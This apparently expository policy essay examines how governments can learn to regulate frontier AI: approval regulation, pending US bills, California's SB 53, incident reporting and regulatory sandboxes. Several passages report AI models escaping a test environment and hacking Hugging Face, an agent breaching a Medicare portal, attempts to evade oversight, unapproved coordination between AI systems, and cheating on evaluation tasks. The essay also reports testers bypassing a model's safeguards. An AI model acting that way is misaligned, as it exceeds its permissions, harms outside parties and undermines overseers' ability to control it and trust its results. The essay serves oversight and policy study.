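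A new medicine goes through something like a staged release. The company tests it on animals, then on healthy volunteers for basic toxicity, then on patients. But the regulator follows the trials as they happen, and the company can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it. After that, the regulator can still require more trials, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

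The GPT-5.6 preview looked a little like this, but the president's executive order had not created a licence that officials could refuse to grant. OpenAI could presumably have gone ahead without their agreement, at some political risk. The informality also made the episode less instructive. An agency with a statutory veto normally has to announce which tests it requires, decide based on a record, and defend a refusal in court if the company sues. Officials who only make a request can skip these steps, and then nobody else learns what persuaded them.

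Giving officials a veto would not be enough either. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works for medicines because several other conditions hold, most of which frontier AI only partly meets.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines a new drug as a distinct thing | Developers and customers keep modifying the model |
| Identifiable firms | Companies come forward because they want patents and approval | The leading developers are well known, but many businesses that adapt their models are not |
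| Measurable risks | Doctors know the common harms and can estimate how often they occur | Catastrophic risk has no well-established indicators |
| Visible testing | Companies register drugs under study, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in trials | Companies do much of the testing themselves and document it inconsistently |
| Visible development | Doctors, insurers and the police make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need large data centres, but small or foreign developers may escape notice |

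Because an AI model can change after approval, it is harder to learn from as well as to control. An approved drug stays the same molecule, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. But a customer can train an approved AI model further or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. The regulator then has to decide whether this is a new product that needs its own approval, and whether earlier incident reports still apply to it. An AI model can also be dangerous before its release, because somebody could steal it and run it, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf rarely hurts anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should also need permission for some large training runs.

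Carpenter and Ezell regard measuring risk as perhaps the most serious obstacle. Many drugs put a heavy load on the liver, so toxicologists look for liver damage, and they have established ways of estimating its probability and severity. With AI, experts can name some possible disasters but cannot estimate how likely they are, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Adversarial testing helps only partly, because testers tend to look for failures they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Test methods have improved since they wrote, but METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the obstacle remains.

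Inspection is the other large gap. As of May 2022, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, and regulators follow hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. AI developers face nothing similar. Carpenter and Ezell sketch several ways in which a regulator could go wrong as a result:

- it never finds out that a laboratory or its models exist;
- it knows the laboratory but sees only some of the tests;
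- it approves the original model and never sees a modified one;
- it sees every test, but the tests miss the dangerous behaviour.

More inspectors would help with the first three. The last would remain even if a company hid nothing.

Some conditions are more favourable to approval regulation. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could report large projects, and the expense keeps the number of developers small. Carpenter and Ezell expect both advantages to shrink if better algorithms make training cheaper or if developers move to countries with weaker rules. They don't think approval regulation is impossible, but they doubt that the conditions for it exist yet.

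### Learning from lighter rules first

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules could help create the missing conditions for approval regulation. Even under a law that only requires registration and reports, officials have to define which models are covered, require informative tests and catch companies that don't comply. They would have to do the same under approval regulation, but with the lighter law they can practise without their mistakes keeping a useful product off the market.

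Drug law developed in roughly this order. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the US government inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones, but did not let it block new ones, although a 1902 law had already required something like approval before sale for vaccines. The government began reviewing new medicines before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress also began to require proof that a medicine worked. In between, pharmacologists and statisticians developed much of the science that regulators needed to judge a clinical trial.

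The FDA kept learning after it gained its veto. People care about whether a drug prevents illness and death, but this can take years to observe. For many drugs, the FDA now accepts an earlier measurement that tends to correlate with these outcomes, such as tumour growth. AI evaluators would benefit from a similar early measurement, but they would first need to observe enough outcomes to show that it predicts them.

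This history is weaker evidence for starting with lighter rules than it may seem. The first and third acts were 56 years apart, while frontier developers now replace their models within months. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that crises drove the changes. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the following year Congress passed the law requiring review before sale. It is hard to tell how much experience under the 1906 act contributed, since the deaths and the better science might have led to the same law without that experience.

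Carpenter and Ezell cite figures that raise a further doubt. When the FDA approves a drug, companies often commit to further studies. For drugs approved in 2008, they made 85 such commitments. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them (31 per cent) and submitted another 8 for review, which left about 60 per cent neither complete nor under review. Some of these studies may just have needed more time, and a single year's drugs are a small sample. But the FDA was an experienced agency, and the companies would need its approval again, which is the incentive to behave well that Carpenter and Ezell describe.

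The figures suggest that regulators get evidence most reliably while a company still needs their permission. That favours approval regulation, where the main tests come before the decision, and counts against allowing a product's release first and collecting the important data later. Lighter AI rules would depend heavily on duties that apply after release, enforced by agencies with less experience than the FDA. An AI regulator might do better if it refused to consider a company's next model until the company had finished the studies it promised for the last one. AI companies release new models so often that they would feel this pressure sooner than drug makers do.

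Carpenter and Ezell warn that their own proposal may not suit the most severe AI risks. If those risks materialise, they may create conditions that are hard to escape, so governments might not get the usual chance to improve the law after a disaster and an inquiry. Carpenter and Ezell accept that these risks may call for stricter rules from the start. Such rules are difficult for governments to apply because the tests are weakest for catastrophic risks.

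### Three bills in Congress

American legislators have been moving towards approval powers. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, would have taken a gradual route, setting up a testing programme and then requiring a plan for standards, certification and licensing that drew on the test data. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from late 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models from the outset. Each would also establish a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

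Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations to assess the companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the July 2026 version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later "substantial modification". Officials would have had 180 days to define that phrase, and would have faced the difficulty that Carpenter and Ezell identified in defining the product.

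Under the July version, all frontier developers had to report critical safety incidents, and large ones also needed an annual audit. The very largest had to retain a verifier that could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Every order had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. If officials had delayed GPT-5.6 under a rule like this, legislators could have read the stated basis for the delay.

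A regulator under the FRONTIER approach would learn mostly by comparing how companies assess danger, which incidents recur, and what auditors object to. But without binding standards, companies may test for different things or in different ways, which would make the results hard to compare.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, comes closest to Carpenter and Ezell's definition. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations would verify the models, as under FRONTIER, so the regulator would often depend on what those organisations chose to examine. But it could receive evidence that seldom exists today, about both the models it rejected and those it approved.

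A regulator that licenses AI models would find it hard to learn from some of its own mistakes. Harm from a model it approved would be widely reported, but it would be unlikely to find out that a model it refused would have been harmless. If it corrected only the errors it could see, it would grow more cautious with each one, whether or not the caution was justified. It could reduce this bias by allowing some doubtful models a limited trial instead of refusing them outright.

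The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before release and before the developer's own staff started using them, which is earlier than outsiders normally get access. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three.

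Evaluators who run the tests themselves can see failed attempts and odd results that a company might leave out of a report. They also learn how to test, which matters in a field with few settled methods. The draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examined GPT-5.6, to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. To enforce the limit, the center would need to measure capability gains between models on a consistent scale. Those measurements would help anyone writing rules for stronger models, even if the center never imposed a limit.

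The draft's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The Secretary might therefore have to decide whether to halt a model when many of the measures for gathering evidence about it had not yet taken effect.

Unlike their predecessors, the three December proposals also leave stronger state laws in place. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July version still barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Carpenter and Ezell regard federalism as a form of experimentation and worry that strict uniformity would make it less useful for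 learning. Different state laws would in principle let officials compare approaches, but a company that sells the same model nationwide may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which would leave little to compare.

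## Model documentation, incident reports and disclosure laws

The state laws that the December bills would leave in place mostly require developers to publish how they test their models and to report certain failures to the authorities. They don't let officials stop a release. Whether these laws lead to better rules depends largely on what developers disclose and how soon.

### What a system card can tell a legislator

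Developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model. Much of it is test results. Scores on hacking or biology tests could help a legislature set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stricter duties begin. But officials also need to know how the developer ran each test. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its biological content filters. This is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, but it doesn't show how much of that ability a member of the public could use.

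The parts on safeguards describe the model's protections and how well they withstood attack. This information could inform a minimum standard, such as requiring safeguards to hold out against skilled testers for a week. A legislator who read how quickly the UK's AI Security Institute bypassed GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards would know that OpenAI could not yet meet such a standard, at least against testers with inside information.

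A card also reports known failures, such as the cheating that METR detected on its software tasks. Officials can turn a recurring failure into a compulsory test, much as OpenAI built its own tests from failures it found during internal use. The card also sets out conditions of use, including who can get access and which abilities the developer has restricted. A regulator that wanted to make one of these conditions compulsory for everyone would first need evidence that it works, which a card written before release can't contain.

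### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each for whether a company has disclosed a particular kind of information. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, each submitted a report on their main model, and the researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

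The average transparency score for AI companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that those two share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, since the industry has little incentive to disclose.

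The fall in the average score is partly due to changes in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. Leaving out xAI and Midjourney would raise the 2025 average only to about 45, so they account for less than a third of the drop. It is harder to tell how much of the rest comes from the stricter indicators.

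What companies leave out may matter more to a regulator than how much they disclose on average. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. A regulator with access to a model can run its own tests, but it can't easily find out what millions of customers do with the model.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that the company's disclosures are true. The 2025 edition covers some models that their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. That edition appeared just before California's disclosure law took effect, so researchers could use the next one to roughly compare disclosure before and after the law if they leave enough indicators unchanged.

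### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was stricter than the later SB 53 and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025) recounts that he wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and that this led to an expert working group. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

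The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

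A large developer must produce three kinds of document:

- a public framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which it must review every year and follow;
- a public transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the day of release, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

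A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts at release, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses, which would rarely help anyone write a safety rule.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

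All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks these rules or its own framework.

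By 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor its first annual report, which will give only anonymous, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* confirms this date. By the same day, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

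This yearly review makes the last step of regulatory learning part of the law, but that step is slow. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general make rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version replaced this power with recommendations from the department to the legislature. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), new California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for them to take effect sooner. A change the department recommends this winter would therefore normally not take effect until January 2028.

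The compulsory review also omits the definition of a critical safety incident, and this was the definition that caused trouble first.

### What the law missed in its first year

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. California judged that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Many people would expect a law about frontier AI to require that such an event be reported to the state.

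The statute's wording makes that view understandable. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count before anyone is hurt, but only if its behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer is the first to judge whether it does. A model can therefore break into another company's systems without the developer having to report it.

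A threshold this high leaves out the minor failures from which nuclear and aviation operators learned. It spares officials many trivial reports, but they will hear about a new kind of failure mainly after it has become disastrous. The threshold will also make the first annual report hard to interpret. If the Office of Emergency Services reports few or no critical incidents, readers might conclude that little went wrong in 2026, even if many smaller failures went unreported.

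California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026)) and in November sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)).

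The agencies issued their recommendations two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they include wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, baseline standards set by the state, and independent testing of companies throughout training, development and deployment.

California went from an incident to a proposed rule in about four months, which is fast for a government. But the evidence came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and the press, and SB 53's reporting channel seems to have contributed little. The law did give officials a written threshold to compare with a real incident, and they learned about their rules from the comparison.

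*Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November with contributors from GovAI and elsewhere, assesses SB 53 about a year after it passed. It treats the law as a critical first step and asks California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also lists questions about implementation, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The law has produced little public evidence so far, so California will have to answer these questions largely from judgement.

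### Companies that set their own tests

A second weakness of SB 53 as a source of evidence is that it lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds and assessment methods. Two companies can comply fully and still produce results that can't be compared, even though the legislature declared in the law's opening findings that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

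OpenAI's system cards have led to a dispute over whether the company is complying with SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, in which it promised to assess each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three in each. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the company's major releases since then had come with these tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times.

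OpenAI is "confident" that it complies. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and says the May document explains how its practices align with regulations. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July incident had just illustrated.

A court would have to settle the legal question. The episode is encouraging for regulatory learning in one respect, because a small organisation with no special access could find a gap by comparing a public promise with public documents. It also exposes a bad incentive. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A vague promise is much harder to break than a promise of detailed assessments. If the attorney general punishes only broken promises, careful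 lawyers will write vaguer frameworks, and the documents will become less informative.

California has begun to create outside checks. According to Moses, one new law, SB 813, lets the state accredit organisations that verify AI models, and another, AB 1405, sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited, although the November recommendations would.

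### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that this is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

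Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and her office announced then that it would take effect on 1 January 2027. The act will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Illinois followed with S.B. 315 in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on documents that the public never sees. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation covering areas such as training data, computing power and energy use, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give a shorter version to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations,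 a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains the requirements in more detail. GovAI notes that the code commits signatories to describing how they intend a model to behave, which gives officials something to compare an incident with.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
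| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if it threatens lives | 72 hours | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |

Models that were already on the European market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

European officials can thus obtain some of the information that the Transparency Index found companies withholding, but outside researchers can't. This access is enough for regulators to learn from if the AI Office has the staff to read the files. The office's own mistakes are harder to catch, though, because a watchdog can't do what the Midas Project did if it isn't allowed to see the documents.

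The New York and California laws may be too similar for regulators to learn much about which approach works best. A company subject to both would probably write one report to meet New York's three-day deadline and send a copy to California, which would make it hard to tell whether reports written in three days are less accurate than those written in California's fifteen.

### Incident reports as data

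OpenAI has published far more about its incidents than SB 53 required. On 16 September 2026 it released six reports under a new disclosure policy, which covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Four more followed in October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), bringing the total to 19, most of them from May or June.

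These reports give regulators real examples for testing a draft definition. But like OpenAI's account of GPT-3 misuse, they omit the total number of uses, so regulators can't calculate a failure rate from them. The company's agents may have carried out ten thousand comparable tasks in those months or a million, and the failure rate would be a hundred times lower if it were a million.

The cluster in May and June is also hard to interpret. A particular model may have behaved badly, investigators may have searched those months hardest after the July incident, or the company may not yet have found the later cases. Suppose that ten incidents occur every month, and that by mid-October a company has found and published eight from June, four from August and one from September. A reader would see a steep improvement although the rate of incidents had not changed. Epidemiologists face the same problem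 with recent infections, and correct for it by estimating how long reports usually take to arrive.

A regulator needs to know the delays to make that correction, and the few that are public are long. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The delay was between 63 and 121 days. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Forlini reports that OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

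The delay between an incident and its report has at least two parts: the time the company takes to notice the incident, which better monitoring shortens, and the time it then takes to report it, which a legal deadline shortens. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, which gives companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents. A company that failed to notice a 1 June incident until 1 September and reported it on 10 September would comply, although the state would have waited 101 days.

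The statute requires reports to include the date of the incident but not the date it was discovered. Unless the Office of Emergency Services asks for the discovery date on its form, it won't be able to tell slow detection from slow reporting, or check from the form whether a company met the deadline. Adding the question would be easy and would give officials a measure of each company's monitoring that they could track from one model to the next.

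Officials could also estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents in its logs, and an auditor who searches the same logs independently finds 10, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company found half of the auditor's incidents, which suggests that it found about half of all incidents and that the total is around 40. This estimate would probably be too low, since both searches are more likely to find the obvious cases, but it would still be more useful to a legislator than the company's count of 20.

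A company may also regret reporting incidents voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed its incidents and then received a subpoena and a lawsuit. The state may well have been right to act, but other developers could conclude that publishing less is safer. US aviation regulators eased this conflict between enforcement and disclosure by giving limited protection from penalties to pilots who promptly report certain unintentional violations. SB 53 eases it slightly by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law.

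### Reports at release or every quarter

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to tying disclosure duties to a model's release. He argues that companies are usually in a great hurry to release, so they will do any work required beforehand quickly and badly, and it will take up safety researchers' time at the worst moment. He also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment. By the time a system card appears, the developer's staff have very likely already been using the model, and a thief could have stolen it. A rule that applies only at release may encourage people to act as though unreleased models were safe.

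Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, within a month or so of each release. The quarterly report would also cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than any the company had released and staff had used it for longer than a set period. Companies could delay publication by a few months to protect their plans. He doesn't want the reporting duty to begin as soon as staff start using a model, because that would make the rush worse and companies would resist it more.

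Later evidence supports his point about internal deployment. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that OpenAI's six September cases all occurred during training or evaluation and involved unreleased models. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, so training and internal tests don't trigger a transparency report. The cases don't prove that most of the risk is internal, though. A developer can watch its own test environments more closely than its customers' computers, so it will find a larger share of the problems that occur in testing.

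The evidence for Greenblatt's claim about rushing is weaker. Haste is a poor explanation for OpenAI's missing risk tiers, because the company left them out of releases from June to September. OpenAI's own explanation, that it relies on a different framework, fits better. Greenblatt's claim is plausible, but for now it rests mainly on what he expects companies under pressure to do. Researchers could test it by counting how often companies correct their system cards after release.

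Separating the report from the release also gives a company less reason to cooperate, because it has already released its model. The FDA had this problem with studies that drug makers promised to complete after approval. Quarterly reports would therefore need their own penalty, but SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

California is already running a partial trial of quarterly reporting, through developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use. But a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, and it only has to summarise "any assessment" it has made, so a company that does few assessments will have little to report. The annual public report covers only critical incidents, so legislators may never learn whether the summaries were any good. The Office of Emergency Services could fix part of this by publishing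 how many summaries it received and whether it asked further questions as a result.

Quarterly reports would in any case be too slow for incidents. If an incident happens at a random point in a quarter, the quarter ends about six weeks later on average. If the company then takes a month to write the report, the average delay is about two and a half months and the longest about four, much like the delay in the Medicare case. Quarterly reporting suits information that changes more slowly, such as what the strongest internal model can do, who uses it and how much of its activity the company monitors.

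Even then, a model may become dangerous between two reports. Greenblatt accepts this risk and relies on a safety buffer, meaning safeguards strong enough for models somewhat more capable than the current one. He would want more frequent reports if progress sped up considerably.

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, likewise argues that safeguards must extend to risky internal uses of advanced models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, adds that companies racing to build human-level AI may have reason to release less of what they build. If they do, a law that requires documents when a model is released will produce fewer of them just as models become more powerful. The version that staff use may also have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the public one, in which case even a careful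 system card for the public version would not accurately describe the internal one.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its law by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one expert said smaller competitors might struggle to afford the new duties. The proposal is still good, because a reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

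## Regulatory sandboxes and their results

Most of the evidence so far comes from developers, who decided for themselves what to test and what to tell officials. In a regulatory sandbox, the company and the regulator agree on the test beforehand. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox to financial companies in 2016. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

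AI sandboxes are newer and have produced few results, so the case for them rests largely on what happened in finance.

### From application to exit report

At first the FCA admitted companies in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. Since August 2021 it has taken applications year-round. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five conditions for entry. A company must do financial business in the UK or support a company that does. Its product must be genuinely new and benefit consumers. The company must also need the sandbox and be ready to start testing.

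Each accepted company gets a case officer, who helps it design the test and understand which rules apply. The test plan limits how much business the company can do. The company also writes an exit plan so that it can stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

The FCA's most common sandbox tool was a restricted authorisation, which let a start-up do regulated business only on the scale of its test. The FCA could also advise a company on how a rule applied to it, waive a rule, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. These tools produce different evidence. When a company tests under guidance, officials learn how the existing rule works with a new product. To learn what would happen without the rule, they have to waive it, and customers then bear some of the risk.

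The FCA also required safeguards suited to each test. One company wanted to give financial advice entirely by software. It sent customers a report straight away but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. A qualified adviser checked the report before the second message was sent. This protected customers, and the adviser's corrections could also serve as a record of the software's errors. In many tests of sending money abroad through digital currencies, the FCA made the company guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

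The company reports to the FCA during the test and submits a final report on the results and its next steps. It can then apply for full authorisation, change its product or give up. The FCA publishes the names of the companies it accepts, but its 2017 report describes many of the tests without naming the companies, so outsiders can't easily check what a particular company found.

### The FCA's first year

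The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied to the first two cohorts. By October 2017, 41 of the 50 had run a test or were running one. The other nine could not start, for reasons such as failing to secure a partner. Three-quarters of the first cohort completed their tests. Of those, around 90 per cent were continuing towards a wider launch, and at least 40 per cent had received investment during or after the test.

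These figures, which the FCA listed as indicators of success, describe how the companies fared. On consumer protection, the FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards and that it had worked out extra ones with the companies. Those safeguards don't show how customers fared, and the report gives no figures for complaints or losses. The FCA cautioned that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about competition.

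Some individual tests were more informative. One company used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. Every transfer took less than an hour, and by the company's own comparison, its rates were better than those of every competitor it looked at. In another test, a large company and a technology firm offered a tool that suggested when customers could afford to save. Its users saved significantly more than a control group of comparable customers. This is stronger evidence, unless the people who agreed to use the tool were already keener to save.

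Because the FCA was helping companies that were trying to do business, it also learned about problems with rules and institutions that had little to do with the companies' technology. Several companies could not get a bank account. Banks appeared to refuse some kinds of business outright, and individual banks applied their own criteria inconsistently. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test. The FCA promised to use what it had learned in its policymaking and supervision, but the 2017 report doesn't name a rule that it changed as a result.

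### Whether the sandbox helped the companies

Economists have since tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the quality of the companies in it. This is difficult because the FCA chose participants for being innovative, so they might have done better than other start-ups anyway.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) used records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019. It first compared companies that had entered the sandbox with companies that would enter later, since the FCA had judged both groups good enough to admit. It then compared participants with outside companies that were similar in age, industry, location and stage of business and had chief executives of the same gender. Hellmann and colleagues matched each participant with one outside company from the same industry and founding year, and also compared participants' performance with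 their own earlier performance.

| Study | Comparison | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelli and colleagues | Earlier entrants with later ones | 56 participants | About 15% more capital raised after entry |
| Cornelli and colleagues | Participants with matched outsiders | 54 participants, 158 outsiders | About 15% more capital raised after entry |
| Hellmann and colleagues | Participants with matched outsiders | 38 of each for fundraising, 46 of each for company accounts | Participants did better |
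| Hellmann and colleagues | Participants before and after the sandbox | The same participants | No evidence of improvement |

The 15 per cent figure is inexact because it depends partly on how Cornelli and colleagues handled zeros. Companies raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so they added one to every amount before taking logarithms. This is common, but it makes the estimate depend on whether amounts are measured in, for example, dollars or millions of dollars. They also found a positive effect with methods designed for data with many zeros, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter, a simpler measure, rose by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1 per cent.

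The effect on funding was strongest in the first six months and disappeared after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues think investors treated admission to the sandbox as a certificate of quality. Young and small companies gained most, and the new money came largely from investors who had not backed the company before, many of them American. Companies gained less if the chief executive had a background in law or finance, which suggests that the case officer's advice was also valuable.

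A later version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found significant positive effects on survival and patenting. These outcomes matter more than early funding, but a company with more money can survive longer and pay for more patent applications even if its product is no better.

Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the FCA may have picked stronger companies without making them grow faster. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues looked at the three years before and the three years after a company entered the sandbox, so they could easily have missed a benefit that lasted less than two years, especially with so few companies in the sample.

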